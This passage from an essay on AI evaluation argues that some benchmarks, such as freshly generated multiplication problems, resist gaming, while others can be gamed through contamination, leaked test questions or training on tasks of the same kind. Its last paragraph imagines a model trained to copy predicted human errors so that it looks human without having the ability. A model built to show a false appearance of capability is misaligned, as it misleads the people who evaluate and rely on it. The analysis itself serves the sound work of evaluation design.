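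The other three kinds depend on the test and on how hard developers optimise for it. Some tests leave almost nothing to exploit. There are about 8 million billion pairs of eight-digit numbers, so no system could memorise all their products. If an examiner generates new pairs each time and allows no outside help, the only practical way to score well is to multiply. However hard developers optimised for this score, they would just get systems that were better at multiplication. We have no complete theory of how Ana multiplies, yet "better than Ana at multiplying eight-digit numbers" is a human-level claim that developers can't easily game, which makes it a counterexample to the argument's conclusion.

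The counterexample works because the task is the capacity being measured. Benchmarks for reasoning or general intelligence can only sample a much wider capacity, so a developer may be able to raise a system's score without improving that capacity. Newly generated tasks prevent a system from memorising answers, but they don't prevent developers from training it on millions of tasks of the same kind, which the ARC Prize Foundation suspects has happened. The Foundation now wants hidden tasks that differ in kind from the published ones, which should help until developers learn what the hidden tasks are like.

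Evaluators also can't always keep test questions secret, because they have to send them to the developer's computers if a model runs only there. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that this creates some risk of leaks for the 120 "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They keep another 120 fully private, but use those to score competition entries.

The pressure to game a test also varies. Developers have little reason to game a test that an independent group runs once and whose results don't affect sales. Even on a famous benchmark, they will exploit a gap only by accident or if doing so is easier than improving the system. Premise five should therefore be that strong optimisation *tends* to exploit gaps that are easy to exploit. That is enough to predict that developers will game many prominent benchmarks, but not that they will game every one.

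### Whether a validated account would stop it

Psychologists have spent over a century validating tests of human ability, but people can still raise their scores by preparing. In 2007, John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies of people who took tests of cognitive ability more than once. Scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, or roughly 4 points on an IQ scale, and by more when people also received coaching. Retaking a test presumably doesn't make people that much more intelligent. The evidence that such a test is valid comes mostly from people who haven't practised it, so it may not apply to people who have.

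OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. An exam board would respond to such a leak by writing new questions and keeping them more secure, not by looking for a better theory of learning. Even a complete theory of how Ana multiplies wouldn't protect a test from someone who had seen the answers.

A validated account of cognition would make some kinds of gaming easier to detect. If it predicted that two versions of a problem should be equally hard for anyone who understood the method, a large gap between a model's scores on them would suggest a shortcut. Designers could also use the account to find parts of an ability that their test had missed. But once researchers published these predictions, developers could train models to match them. If the account predicted that people who use Ben's method sometimes forget the last step and answer 425,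 a developer could train a model to make the same mistake at the same rate. The model would then look more human without multiplying as Ben does.
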